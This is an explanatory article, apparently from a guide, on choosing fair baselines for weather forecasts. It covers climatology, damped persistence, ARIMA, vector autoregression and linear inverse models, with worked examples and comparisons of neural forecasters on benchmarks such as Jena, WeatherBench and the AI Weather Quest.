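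A persistence forecast for sunlight assumes that cloud cover stays the same, as measured by the ratio of observed to clear-sky irradiance. If a sensor measures 300 W/m² at 09:00 and a cloudless sky would give 500, the ratio is 0.6. If a cloudless sky would give 750 W/m² at 11:00, the forecast for 11:00 is 0.6 × 750 = 450 W/m². If the baseline repeated the last value of 300, a forecaster would earn skill just for predicting that the sun climbs until noon. The ratio is undefined at night and unstable when the sun is near the horizon, so it is best to leave those hours out of the score.

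### Building a climatology

The first step in building a climatology is to choose a span of years, usually 30. *WeatherBench 2* uses 1990 to 2019, which ends just before its test year of 2020. Its climatology is the mean of the ERA5 data for each grid point, day of the year and time of day.

If the anomalies have a standard deviation of 3 °C, the average of 30 independent readings has a standard error of 3/√30, or 0.55 °C. The normal temperature for 14 April could easily come out half a degree above the one for 15 April for no physical reason. WeatherBench 2 therefore averages over a sliding window of 61 days, with weights that fall linearly to zero about a month either side of the date. Neighbouring days resemble each other and distant ones get little weight, so with the April station's day-to-day autocorrelation of 0.73, the window is equivalent to about seven independent readings per year.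 This cuts the standard error to about 0.2 °C.

Smoothing flattens the seasonal cycle. A 61-day window with these weights reduces the amplitude of a yearly sine wave by about 2%. At a station whose normal temperature swings 10 °C above and below its annual average, the smoothed climatology is about 0.2 °C too cool in midsummer and 0.2 °C too warm in midwinter. Equal weights across the same 61 days would reduce the amplitude about twice as much. For a station with only a few years of readings, a small number of sine waves fitted to the yearly and daily cycles can replace the window.

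Some variables need a different kind of average. The plain average of wind directions of 350° and 10° is 180°, the opposite of the true mean direction, so a climatology of wind should average the eastward and northward components. The right average also depends on the error measure, because the mean minimizes squared error while the median minimizes absolute error. In most places the median hourly rainfall is zero, so a rain forecaster scored on MAE has to beat a climatology that always predicts no rain.

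The average must exclude the test period. With n independent years and no smoothing, the climatology has an MSE of σ²(1 + 1/n) in a new year, where σ² is the variance of the anomalies. If the year under test is one of the n years, its own value pulls the average towards it, and the MSE falls to σ²(1 − 1/n). The difference is small with 30 years but large with five. *AIFS-SUBS* (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026) tested an ECMWF learned model for forecasts up to six weeks ahead on the years 2007 to 2011, and computed each year's anomalies from the average of the other four. A climatology forecast made this way has an MSE of 1.25σ². Including the year itself would have lowered it to 0.8σ² and made the baseline unfairly hard to beat.

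Warming has the opposite effect and makes climatology too easy to beat. Suppose a place warms by 0.3 °C per decade. The average of 1990 to 2019 is centred 15.5 years before 2020, so it is almost 0.5 °C too cold for that year. If the anomalies have a standard deviation of 3 °C, this raises the climatology's MSE by only 2%. On a tropical island with a standard deviation of 1 °C, it raises the MSE by 22%, and a forecaster would get credit for avoiding that extra error just by accounting for the warmth of recent years. WeatherBench 2 does not correct for this drift.

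One remedy is to use fewer, more recent years, although a shorter average is noisier. With warming of 0.3 °C per decade, a standard deviation of 3 °C and seven independent readings per year, noise and drift together add about 0.27 °C² to the MSE for a five-year climatology, 0.14 for 15 years and 0.26 for 30 years. Another is to remove the trend. *S2S-JEPA* (2026), which evaluates a learned model for forecasts several weeks ahead, subtracts a fitted linear trend from the temperature forecasts and another from the observations "so that the warming trend does not count as skill". It leaves pressure and rain uncorrected because their trends are weaker.

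Warming hardly affects the persisted anomaly. Its formula subtracts the climatology at the start time and adds the climatology at the forecast time, so a constant error in the climatology cancels. Damped persistence leaves a fraction 1 − a of the error, which grows towards the full error as the lead time increases.

A forecaster that issues probabilities needs a probabilistic baseline. WeatherBench 2 treats each of the 30 past years as one member of an ensemble. Its forecast for noon on 14 April 2020 is the set of 30 values for noon on 14 April from 1990 to 2019. If three of them are below freezing, the probability of frost is 10%. WeatherBench 2 does not smooth these values, because averaging over neighbouring days would remove the scatter that the ensemble has to represent.

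If the anomalies are roughly normally distributed, damped persistence can also give a probabilistic forecast, which is a normal distribution centred on the damped value with standard deviation σ√(1 − a²). The distribution is narrow at short lead times and widens to the full climatological spread as the autocorrelation a falls to zero.

### Which baseline wins

Climatology forecasts an anomaly of zero, so its MSE is the variance of the anomalies, σ². For persistence with any damping factor a, the MSE from the previous section can be rearranged into two parts:

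MSE = [(1 − ρ²) + (a − ρ)²] σ²

The first part is the error that remains with the best possible factor, a = ρ. The second is the penalty for using any other factor. Climatology is the case a = 0, with a penalty of ρ², and the undamped persisted anomaly is the case a = 1, with a penalty of (1 − ρ)². The two penalties are equal at ρ = 0.5, the threshold from the previous section. Damped persistence with a = ρ is the best linear combination of climatology and persistence, and has no penalty.

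The formula also shows that the damping factor need not be very accurate. If the true autocorrelation is 0.7, using 0.6 adds only 0.01σ² to the unavoidable mean squared error of 0.51σ². Even a year or two of readings will usually give a factor close enough to make damped persistence a better baseline than either persistence or climatology alone.

The next table shows the RMSE of all three forecasts as a multiple of σ, assuming that the April station's autocorrelation declines at a steady rate from 0.73 at a lag of one day.

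| Lead time | ρ | Climatology | Persisted anomaly | Damped persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.92 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 1 day | 0.73 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 2 days | 0.53 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 3 days | 0.39 | 1 | 1.11 | 0.92 |
| 5 days | 0.21 | 1 | 1.26 | 0.98 |
| 10 days | 0.04 | 1 | 1.38 | 1.00 |

Persistence and climatology have the same RMSE after 2.2 days, when ρ falls to 0.5. The RMSE of persistence then keeps rising until it levels off at √2, or 1.41, times that of climatology. By then today's anomaly is uncorrelated with the outcome, so persistence has two independent sources of error of equal size, today's anomaly and the anomaly on the day being forecast, while climatology has only the second. In the WeatherBench data, rain had nearly reached this ceiling after three days, since its R-squared of −0.87 corresponds to an RMSE 1.37 times that of the constant forecast.

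Damping also helps most at the crossing point. When ρ is 0.5, climatology and persistence both have an MSE of σ², while their best combination has an MSE of 0.75σ². A forecaster with a skill of 0.25 over either baseline therefore has no skill over the combination.

Allan Murphy concluded in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* that using the optimal combination as the baseline lowers the skill scores of many operational forecasts, in some conditions substantially. Suppose a two-day forecaster at the April station has an RMSE of 0.6σ. Its MSE skill is 0.64 against climatology, 0.61 against persistence and 0.50 against damped persistence, which is the optimal combination of the two. That is still a good forecaster, but a second one with an RMSE of 0.85σ would have a skill of 0.28 against climatology and practically none against damped persistence.

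These results assume that the variance and autocorrelation stay the same all year. At many stations, winter anomalies are larger than summer ones, so it is better to estimate σ and ρ by season. The √2 ceiling applies only to anomalies. A last-value forecast of raw temperature from afternoon to night can do much worse, because its error includes the whole daily cycle.

### Tomorrow's temperature in Jena

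François Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* has a well-known exercise in which persistence is hard to beat. It uses 420,551 readings from 2009 to 2016, when a weather station at the Max Planck Institute for Biogeochemistry in Jena, Germany, recorded 14 quantities every ten minutes. A network receives hourly readings of all 14 quantities from the previous five days and predicts the temperature 24 hours after the last reading.

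The first half of the record is for training, the next quarter for validation (choosing between versions of a network) and the last quarter for testing. The baseline forecast is the current temperature. At a lead time of exactly 24 hours, this form of persistence is identical to forecasting the reading from the same hour the day before, and it differs from persisting the anomaly by at most one day's seasonal change.

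| Forecast | Validation MAE (°C) | Test MAE (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 2.44 | 2.62 |
| Small fully connected network | Close to persistence, but not reliably | |
| Convolutional network | About 2.9 | |
| LSTM | 2.39 | 2.55 |

The convolutional network, which slides the same small filters along the full five days, was about 19% worse than persistence. Chollet attributes this to mornings and evenings behaving differently, and to the network's pooling steps, which destroy much of the information about which readings are the most recent. The fully connected network could in principle have copied the latest temperature to its output, but training did not reliably produce even that solution.

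The LSTM beat persistence, with a skill of 0.027 on the test data and 0.020 on the validation data. Both forecasts had larger errors in the test years, which were evidently harder to predict. Comparing the LSTM's validation error of 2.39 °C with persistence's test error of 2.62 °C would give a skill of 0.09, more than three times the skill on either dataset.

Damped persistence would be a fairer baseline for the LSTM, whose result the textbook presents as a demonstration of machine learning's value on this task. The ratio of its MSE to that of the persisted anomaly is (1 − ρ²) / [2(1 − ρ)] = (1 + ρ)/2, so damping multiplies the RMSE by √((1 + ρ)/2). If the autocorrelation of Jena's temperature anomalies at 24 hours were 0.7, the multiplier would be √0.85 ≈ 0.92, a cut of about 8%. If the MAE fell in the same proportion, it would drop from 2.62 to about 2.42 °C, below the LSTM's 2.55 °C.

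This calculation assumes an autocorrelation of 0.7, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that exact value. Damping would match the LSTM's 2.7% improvement at an autocorrelation of 0.89 and exceed it at any lower value. For normally distributed errors, an MAE of 2.62 °C means an RMSE of about 3.3 °C. With that RMSE, an autocorrelation of 0.89 would require anomalies with a standard deviation of about 7 °C, which seems too large for central Germany. A standard deviation of 4 to 5 °C would put the autocorrelation between 0.66 and 0.78, and damping would then cut the RMSE by 6 to 9%.

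Damping can lower the RMSE without lowering the MAE, as it probably did in the Los Angeles smog example. Damped persistence also needs the date and hour, which the exercise discards before training. The hour can be inferred from the daily cycle in the network's inputs, but the season has to be estimated from the weather. The fair test is to give the network the date and hour and compare it with damped persistence, using a climatology from the four training years. This takes a few lines of code and would show whether the other 13 variables and the five days of history are useful.

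### Beyond ten days

Ten days ahead, damped persistence at the April station is almost identical to climatology. Physical and learned models keep some skill for longer, but most of the information in the initial state of the atmosphere is gone after about two weeks, according to ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026). The slow influence of the ocean and the land is still weak at that range. Even matching climatology three or four weeks ahead is difficult. ECMWF has run a public competition on this problem, the AI Weather Quest, since August 2025.

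Teams submit real-time forecasts every week for two periods, days 19 to 25 and days 26 to 32. They forecast the week's average temperature near the ground, average pressure at sea level, and total precipitation. As ECMWF's *Evaluation System* explains, the forecasts are probabilities for five categories, or quintiles, which for temperature run from the coldest fifth of past weeks to the warmest. The quintile boundaries come from 100 samples, drawn from 20 years of ERA5 with five dates per year at two-day intervals around the target date. These samples carry less information than 100 independent weeks would, because weeks that start two days apart share five of their seven days.

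The climatology forecast gives every category a probability of 20%. The score is the ranked probability skill score (RPSS), which compares cumulative probabilities, so small misses are penalized less than large ones. For example, a team might give the five categories, from cold to warm, probabilities of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%. The cumulative probabilities are then 0.10, 0.25, 0.45, 0.70 and 1. If the week falls in the warmest fifth, the correct cumulative values are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the squared differences add up to 0.765. Climatology's squared differences add up to 1.2, so the RPSS is 1 − 0.765/1.2 = 0.36. If the week falls in the coldest fifth, the same forecast scores −0.47. Over a season, ECMWF adds up the errors across all places and weeks before dividing.

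Every place has the same 20% chance of each category, which avoids the false skill that Hamill and Juras found when pooling different climates. However, warming still affects the Quest's climatology. The average of the previous 20 years is about 0.3 °C too cold for a place that warms by 0.3 °C per decade. A forecast that corrected only for this shift would have an RPSS of about 0.01 where weekly temperatures have a standard deviation of 2.5 °C, but about 0.13 in a tropical climate with a standard deviation of 0.6 °C, which would be a very good score by the Quest's standards.

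Two full seasons of results, autumn 2025 and winter 2025/26, show how hard climatology is to beat. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) compares the best models of the ten leading teams, averaging over the three variables. Five beat climatology at both lead times in autumn, and seven did in winter. The number of models that submitted every forecast for a season rose almost in proportion, from 13 to 18 (Loegel, Talib and colleagues, 2026, *AI Weather Quest at mid-year*).

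A model called MicroDuet led in both seasons. Its developers describe it in Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026), *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*. For autumn precipitation it had an RPSS of 0.06 to 0.07, which means that its errors were 6 to 7% smaller than climatology's. The physical models of six national and international centres, including ECMWF's, all did worse than climatology on precipitation, even after correction for their known biases. Their combined forecast did slightly better than climatology. (Two of the paper's authors also wrote ECMWF's analysis of the competition, but the scores, forecasts and scoring code are public.)

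MicroDuet corrects ECMWF's physical forecasts with two components. One learns the typical errors for each place, date and category. The other, Persistence++, blends the physical forecast with recent observations and climatology, extending the combination that Murphy recommended as a baseline. In tests on 2016 to 2024, Persistence++ alone significantly improved on ECMWF's bias-corrected forecasts of every variable at both lead times, except for pressure in the fourth week. Recent weather evidently still helps predict the weather three weeks later, at least for weekly averages and in combination with a physical model. A serious baseline at this range should therefore include damped persistence, even if its advantage over climatology is small.

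Models that learn only from past data and use no physical forecast have done less well. Talib and colleagues found that the best of them improved significantly on ECMWF's physical model mainly for precipitation. Schloer and colleagues entered a version of AIFS-SUBS, which scored slightly better on average than the physical model over 29 weeks. The physical model was better on temperature, and AIFS-SUBS was significantly better on precipitation in the third week, but the overall difference was too small to show which model was better over so few weeks. ECMWF announced in December 2026 that it had started running AIFS-SUBS experimentally in real time.

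ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* lists CMAandFDU (from the China Meteorological Administration and Fudan University), SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42 as top scorers that presented their methods after the March to May season. MicroDuet's team was not among them. By the end of the first year, more than 45 teams had taken part, and ECMWF (2026) reported that the number of models scoring above climatology had grown from season to season.

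ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) reports that most of that growth came from new entrants. The organisers had counted again after a board member asked how much of it was due to newcomers, and they found that the number of skilful models among those present in at least 80% of the weeks had stayed fairly stable. Talib and colleagues interpreted the early results as technical progress. Scores were also particularly high during the current El Niño–Southern Oscillation event and recent heatwaves, when the atmosphere was presumably easier to predict. The organisers plan to add a harder baseline to the leaderboards, an average of the learned models' own forecasts.

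## ARIMA, vector autoregression and other statistical baselines

Damped persistence uses only the latest anomaly. The next baselines add earlier values of the same variable, and then other variables. All are linear, meaning that each forecast is a weighted sum of past values, and most take seconds to fit on a laptop. A neural network can in principle represent any of them, so if it fails to beat them, its extra complexity has not improved the forecast.

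### From damped persistence to ARIMA

An autoregression of order p, or AR(p), forecasts the next anomaly from the last p anomalies:

x̂(t + 1) = φ₁x(t) + φ₂x(t − 1) + … + φₚx(t − p + 1)

With p = 1, this is damped persistence. Least squares chooses the weights φ that minimize the squared one-step errors over the training years. For the eight April days in the first section, it gives φ = 29/31 = 0.94. This is higher than the autocorrelation of 0.73 because the last day has no following day and is therefore left out of the denominator. With years of data, the two estimates agree.

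A second weight makes the forecast depend on whether a warm spell is building or fading. Suppose φ₁ = 0.9, φ₂ = −0.2, and today is 4 °C warmer than normal. If yesterday was 2 °C warmer than normal, the forecast for tomorrow is 3.6 − 0.4 = 3.2 °C above normal. If yesterday was 5 °C warmer, the forecast is 3.6 − 1.0 = 2.6 °C. Damped persistence gives 3.0 °C in both cases. The second weight lowers the MSE by φ₂², or only 4%.

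ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) adds two more settings. The first, q, is the number of recent forecast errors in the weighted sum. Including them helps when the readings contain instrument noise. The second, d, is the number of times to replace the series by its step-to-step changes. This differencing suits share prices, which don't return to a fixed average. Weather anomalies return to zero, so d should normally be 0. An ARIMA with d = 1 and no other terms is the same as a persistence forecast.

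A reasonable way to fit one is:

1. Subtract the climatology, using the training years only.
2. Set d = 0 and fit every combination of p from 0 to 5 and q from 0 to 2 on the training years, which makes 18 models.
3. Issue forecasts with each model throughout the validation period, at the lead time that matters, and keep the one with the smallest error.
4. Check the autocorrelation of its one-step errors. If successive errors still resemble each other, the model is missing something, often part of the daily cycle.
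5. Fix the choice, then score the model on the test period.

For a station with a short record, the climatology in step 1 can be a sum of sine and cosine waves:

c(t) = m + Σ [aₖ cos(2πkd/365.25) + bₖ sin(2πkd/365.25)] + Σ [eⱼ cos(2πjh/24) + gⱼ sin(2πjh/24)]

Here d is the day of the year and h the hour. Two yearly waves and three daily ones take 11 weights, including the mean m. Adding the products of yearly and daily terms, which lets the daily cycle be larger in summer, brings the total to 35, compared with 8,766 if each hour of the year had its own average. Most ARIMA software accepts the waves as extra regressors and fits their weights together with the ARIMA coefficients. The textbook alternative, seasonal ARIMA, relates each value to the one a full cycle earlier, which works for the daily cycle of 24 hourly steps but hardly for the yearly cycle of 8,766.

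Exponential smoothing is simpler. It keeps a running level s and moves it part of the way towards each new reading:

s(t) = αo(t) + (1 − α)s(t − 1)

Simple exponential smoothing keeps a running level and moves it a fraction α of the way toward each new reading. With α = 0.5 and a starting level of 4 m/s, wind readings of 7 and 5 m/s give levels of 5.5 and then 5.25 m/s. The latest level is the forecast for all later times. Persistence is the case α = 1, which carries every gust into the forecast, so some smoothing usually helps with wind a few minutes ahead. The method is equivalent to ARIMA(0,1,1), so its forecasts never return to the climatological average, which makes it a poor baseline several days ahead. Versions with a trend term do even worse if they extend a morning's warming into the evening.

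### Direct regression on recent values

An ARIMA model predicts one step ahead and reaches longer lead times by using its own forecasts in place of readings. Linear regression can skip the intermediate steps by regressing the outcome at t + τ directly on the last L readings, with separate weights for each lead time τ. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, recommend repeated one-step forecasts when the one-step model is very accurate and the lead time is short. Direct forecasts are better at long lead times, where the errors of repeated steps build up.

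Recent papers on linear forecasting give such regressions names like DLinear, NLinear, RLinear and FITS. Toner and Darlow (2024) prove in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* that these are all essentially ordinary linear regression, some with a constraint on the weights. DLinear, which splits the history into a moving average and a remainder before weighting each part, can produce exactly the same forecasts as a regression without the split. Toner and Darlow also found that the exact least-squares solution forecast better than models trained step by step like neural networks in 72% of the test settings. The linear baseline therefore needs no special design, though a small penalty on large weights (ridge regression) helps when the inputs nearly duplicate one another.

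NLinear constrains its weights for each lead time to add up to 1, so if the whole input window is 3 °C warmer, the forecast is 3 °C warmer too, even five days ahead. Like a persistence forecast, it carries the full difference forward without damping. This protects the model when the test season differs from the training season, but removes the pull towards climatology.

### Two variables worked by hand

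Vector autoregression (VAR) forecasts several anomalies together, each from the past values of all of them. With one past value per variable, the forecast is x̂(t + 1) = Ax(t), where x is the list of anomalies and A is a matrix of weights. Each row of A is an ordinary regression. Take temperature and pressure at an invented station, with

A = [[0.8, 0.1], [0, 0.7]]

Tomorrow's temperature anomaly is 0.8 times today's plus 0.1 times today's pressure anomaly. Tomorrow's pressure anomaly is 0.7 times today's, regardless of temperature. Today's temperature is 4 °C above normal and today's pressure is 2 hPa below normal.

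| | Temperature anomaly (°C) | Pressure anomaly (hPa) |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 4 | −2 |
| One day ahead | 0.8 × 4 + 0.1 × (−2) = 3.0 | 0.7 × (−2) = −1.4 |
| Two days ahead | 0.8 × 3.0 + 0.1 × (−1.4) = 2.26 | 0.7 × (−1.4) = −0.98 |

Multiplying A by itself gives the two-day weights, A² = [[0.64, 0.15], [0, 0.49]]. The weight of pressure on temperature grows from 0.10 to 0.15 because today's low pressure cools tomorrow and, since the pressure only partly recovers by then, also cools the day after. The diagonal entries of this A are also its eigenvalues, the factors by which its patterns shrink at each step. If any eigenvalue of a fitted VAR exceeds 1 in size, repeated forecasts grow without limit, so the eigenvalues are worth checking before scoring the model.

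If the random shocks to both variables are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, the VAR's one-day MSE for temperature is 1.00. The best possible forecast from temperature alone has an MSE of 1.02, so adding pressure gives a skill of 0.02. If the weight on pressure were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the skill would be 0.14. The benefit grows roughly with the square of the weight, so a variable with a clear physical influence can still add almost nothing to a forecast.

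### What a VAR says about the extra variables

A separate ARIMA for each variable uses only that variable's history. A VAR adds the other variables but stays linear, and a neural network adds nonlinearity. Scoring all three on the same test data therefore helps separate the gain from using the other variables from the gain from nonlinearity. Suppose that ARIMA has an MSE of 4.0, the VAR 3.4 and the network 3.3 (invented figures). The network's skill is 0.18 over ARIMA but only 0.03 over the VAR, whose own skill over ARIMA is 0.15. In this example, most of the network's advantage over ARIMA can be achieved by a linear model that uses the other variables.

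A VAR that fails to beat ARIMA is harder to interpret, because the other variables may carry no useful information or the VAR may have too many weights for the data. With 24 hourly readings of each of the Jena station's 14 quantities, a VAR has 4,704 weights, while 14 separate autoregressions have 336 in total. *SPINEX-TimeSeries* (2024) warns that VARs with too many weights can forecast poorly, and *Learning Predictive Leading Indicators for Forecasting Time Series Systems* (2017) calls the single-variable autoregression "typically hard to beat" for large VARs, unless someone with domain knowledge picks the inputs. The usual remedy is a penalty that shrinks the weights, with its strength chosen on validation data.

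Neural networks can also lose accuracy when they model variables jointly. *Beyond Holistic Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports over 20,000 evaluations of forecasters assembled from interchangeable parts. Treating each variable separately generally lowered the error, but did significantly worse on datasets with strongly correlated variables. *Transformer Modeling for Both Scalability and Performance in Multivariate Time Series* (Lee and Clark, 2025) describes a growing consensus that mixing variables indiscriminately adds noise, and presents a network that passes information between variables through a narrow channel.

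A VAR also can't capture some influences. A south wind warms a station only if the air to the south is warmer, so the effect depends on the product of wind speed and temperature difference. Its weighted sum can't represent that effect unless the product is added as an input. A tie between VAR and ARIMA therefore rules out only a useful linear influence.

### The linear inverse model

A VAR for the whole globe would be impossibly large. Sonny-ENS works with 2.4 million numbers at a time, and a matrix relating all of them to each other would have almost six trillion entries. Climate scientists reduce the data first. They use principal component analysis to find the few spatial patterns that account for most of the variance, and then fit a VAR to the strengths of those patterns. This is the linear inverse model, which they usually write in continuous time:

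dx/dt = Mx + Bη

Here x holds the pattern strengths, M describes how the patterns decay and affect one another, and Bη is random forcing. The forecast for lead time τ is e^(Mτ)x(t). M is ln(A)/τ₀, where A is the VAR matrix fitted at a single lag τ₀. In the worked example, M is [[−0.223, 0.134], [0, −0.357]] per day. It reproduces the one-day and two-day forecasts above and gives a 12-hour forecast of 3.46 °C and −1.67 hPa. Fitting the matrix again at twice the lag and comparing the result with A² tests the model. If they differ by more than sampling error, the system has memory or nonlinearity that the model leaves out.

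*Learning Climate Variability from Scarce Data with Diffusion Models* (2026) uses linear inverse models that represent each monthly map of tropical Pacific sea surface temperature with ten numbers. These models are realistic enough that the paper trains its neural network on 120,000 months of artificial data from them. One version transforms skewed variables to make them nearly normal, runs the linear model, and transforms the result back. The same approach can help a VAR with wind speed, but rain has too many exact zeros for any such transformation to make it normal.

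A linear model can also be part of the forecaster being judged. *A comparison of data-driven approaches to build low-dimensional ocean models* (2021) describes hybrids in which a network learns only what a linear regression leaves unexplained. Switching off the network in such a hybrid shows how much it contributes.

### How a badly set ARIMA flatters its rival

Papers often include ARIMA as the traditional method that a new network beats, and it is easy to set up the comparison so that ARIMA does worse. At the station from the R-squared section, the normal temperature varies by 10 °C either side of its annual average. Suppose a network's next-day forecasts there have an MSE of 5.0 °C², slightly worse than persistence at 4.9.

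| How the ARIMA is set up | Its MSE (°C²) | Apparent skill of the network |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 on anomalies, new reading every day | 4.2 | −0.19 |
| p = 1 on raw temperatures, new reading every day | 4.8 | −0.05 |
| p = 1 on anomalies, one forecast for the whole test year | 9.0 | 0.44 |
| p = 1 on raw temperatures, one forecast for the whole test year | 59 | 0.92 |
| d = 1 on raw temperatures, one forecast issued in midwinter | 159 | 0.97 |

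A network without skill thus appears to have a skill of 0.97. The last three rows use an ARIMA fitted to the training data to make a single forecast as long as the test period. Within days, that forecast settles to climatology, the annual mean or the last midwinter reading, depending on the setup. The network receives new readings before every forecast, so the comparison is between one-day forecasts and forecasts up to a year ahead.

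The network and the ARIMA should both receive every new reading as input when it arrives. Their weights should be re-estimated on the same schedule, so if the network trains only once, the ARIMA's weights should stay fixed too. The comparison should also include a baseline with the same variables and length of history as the network. A network that takes in five days of 14 variables should be compared with a regression on the same inputs, as well as with the single-variable ARIMA.

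Bad data can also ruin a baseline. In a test of forecasting software, *Merlion* (2021) reports an RMSE of 968,048 for a VAR on counts from a Seattle trail, against 41.66 for a method based on decision trees. The series contains outliers several orders of magnitude above its mean. On electricity-grid data, the same kind of VAR had the lowest error of the three methods tested. A weather station that records missing temperatures as −999 could produce a similar result. An implausibly large RMSE is a reason to fix the baseline before comparing anything with it.

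Statistical baselines also need the same chance at tuning as the model being tested. *CombinationTS* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that forcing every model into one fixed setting can handicap some of them, while reporting each model's best result rewards luck. A fair compromise is to give each forecaster the same number of trials and select its settings on validation data. If researchers try 50 versions of their network but use the software's default ARIMA, part of the network's lead comes from the extra tuning.

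### Five transformers and the last reading

The best-known case of simple baselines beating neural forecasters involved weather data. Transformers, the neural networks behind large language models, compute how much each part of their input should influence every other part. From about 2019, researchers adapted them to long time series. Zeng and colleagues compared five of these adapted models with simple methods on nine datasets. One dataset, Weather, has 21 variables recorded every ten minutes for a year.

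One of the simple methods repeated the last reading. Another was a direct linear regression, which applied one set of weights to every variable's own history and ignored the other variables. The scores below average all 21 variables, in units of their standard deviations, and all the steps up to the horizon. (Such averages have faults of their own.)

| Horizon | MAE, last value repeated | MAE, best transformer | MSE, last value repeated | MSE, best transformer | MSE, linear regression |
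|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 steps (16 hours) | 0.254 | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.217 | 0.176 |
| 192 steps (32 hours) | 0.292 | 0.336 | 0.309 | 0.276 | 0.218 |
| 336 steps (56 hours) | 0.338 | 0.380 | 0.377 | 0.339 | 0.262 |
| 720 steps (5 days) | 0.394 | 0.428 | 0.465 | 0.403 | 0.326 |

Repeating the last reading, the weakest form of persistence, had a lower MAE than all five transformers at all four horizons. The best transformer, FEDformer, beat it on squared error, with a skill of 0.16 at 96 steps. Persistence is exactly right when nothing changes but can be far off when something does, so it does worse on squared error. The linear regression beat every transformer on both measures, and its MSE at 96 steps was 19% lower than FEDformer's.

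In earlier papers, transformers predicted all the steps at once, while the non-transformer baselines repeated one-step forecasts and accumulated errors. Zeng and colleagues suspected that this difference explained much of the transformers' apparent advantage. When a linear model also predicted all the steps at once, the advantage disappeared.

### Newer scores on the same data

The transformers in that comparison are now old. *vLinear* (Yue, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares newer models on the Weather dataset, giving each an input of 96 readings. The next table shows averages over the four horizons. Its first row comes from Liang and colleagues, who allowed inputs of up to 512 readings, and its last two rows are averages of the 2022 results.

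| Forecaster | Type | MSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination chosen by Liang and colleagues | Small, simple networks | 0.222 | 0.256 |
| TimeMixer++ | Transformer | 0.226 | 0.262 |
| vLinear | Linear layers with a small nonlinear network | 0.233 | 0.256 |
| iTransformer | Transformer | 0.258 | 0.279 |
| PatchTST | Transformer | 0.259 | 0.281 |
| DLinear | Linear regression | 0.265 | 0.317 |
| FEDformer | Transformer, 2022 | 0.309 | 0.360 |
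| Last value repeated | Persistence | 0.353 | 0.320 |

Plain linear regression is no longer among the most accurate methods. TimeMixer++ has an MSE 15% lower than DLinear's, and DLinear's MAE is hardly lower than that of repeating the last reading. Lee and Clark write that newer transformers have adequately answered the challenge from linear models, and these results support that for the best of them. PatchTST and iTransformer, however, beat DLinear by only 2 to 3% in MSE. Yue and colleagues closed the gap to PatchTST just by training DLinear to minimize a different error measure, which lowered its MSE to 0.259.

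The length of the input matters even more. *TFB* (2024), a benchmark covering many fields, tested inputs of 96, 336 and 512 readings. It reports an MSE of 0.225 for PatchTST and 0.239 for DLinear, averaged over the same four horizons. With a longer input and some tuning, PatchTST, published in 2023, matches TimeMixer++ in the 2026 table. A new model that leads by 0.01 with 96 readings might not lead if the other models were given the input lengths that suit them best.

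*TFB* also shows how weak a published statistical baseline can be. Its linear regression has an average error of 0.285 on Weather, although Toner and Darlow's proof means that it should be able to match DLinear's 0.239. Its VAR averages 0.440, which is worse than repeating the last reading, so a model can beat that VAR and still lose to persistence. In the benchmark's tests on single series, linear regression had the lowest error on more of the seasonal series than any of the 20 other methods, yet its average error was billions of times that of a naive forecast, presumably because a few unstable fits produced enormous errors. A VAR can do much better than the one in *TFB*. In *A Practical Approach to Causal Inference over Time* (2024), VAR and DLinear both consistently beat two neural networks on two datasets outside meteorology.

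The 2026 benchmark studies still find little benefit from complicated networks. Wang and colleagues removed the main processing stage from forecasting models and passed its input through unchanged. On six datasets, including Weather, these simplified models often matched or beat complete transformers, provided the input data was in a suitable form. Liang and colleagues attribute 63% of the variation in error to how a model normalizes its input, and only 8% to the network's architecture. Normalizing usually means subtracting the recent average from the input and adding it back to the forecast. Much of the advantage therefore comes from a step close to persistence. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) argues that small improvements on such fixed benchmarks risk becoming the goal of the research.

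None of this applies to global forecasting. Data from a single station contain no information about the weather upwind, which limits how much a better neural network can learn from them. On the WeatherBench grid, linear regression was much less accurate than ECMWF's physical model.

### Two to six weeks ahead

Simple learned models have done best at lead times where most forecasts barely beat climatology. Mouatadid, Orenstein and colleagues (2021), in *SubseasonalClimateUSA*, forecast two-week average temperature and total precipitation at 862 points across the United States, every Wednesday from 2011 to 2020. They improved three standard methods with light statistical learning:

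- Climatology++ averages past values in a window around the target date, and chooses the width of the window and the number of years from past performance.
- CFSv2++ corrects the average error of CFSv2, the US operational physical model, after averaging forecasts from several start dates.
- Persistence++ fits a least-squares regression at each point, with climatology, recent observations and the CFSv2 forecast as inputs.

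The models they were compared with included Informer, one of the five transformers in the 2022 comparison; N-BEATS, a neural network with a strong record in forecasting competitions; and Prophet, a regression on trend and seasonal terms. The paper reports errors relative to a bias-corrected CFSv2, converted below to RMSE skill against climatology.

| Forecast | Temperature, weeks 3–4 | Temperature, weeks 5–6 | Precipitation, weeks 3–4 | Precipitation, weeks 5–6 |
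|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence++ | 0.059 | 0.036 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| CFSv2++ | 0.058 | 0.043 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Climatology++ | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| Prophet | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Bias-corrected CFSv2 | −0.001 | −0.030 | −0.084 | −0.081 |
| Informer | −0.41 | −0.44 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| N-BEATS | −0.47 | −0.57 | −0.29 | −0.31 |
| Persistence | −1.10 | −1.78 | −0.39 | −0.43 |

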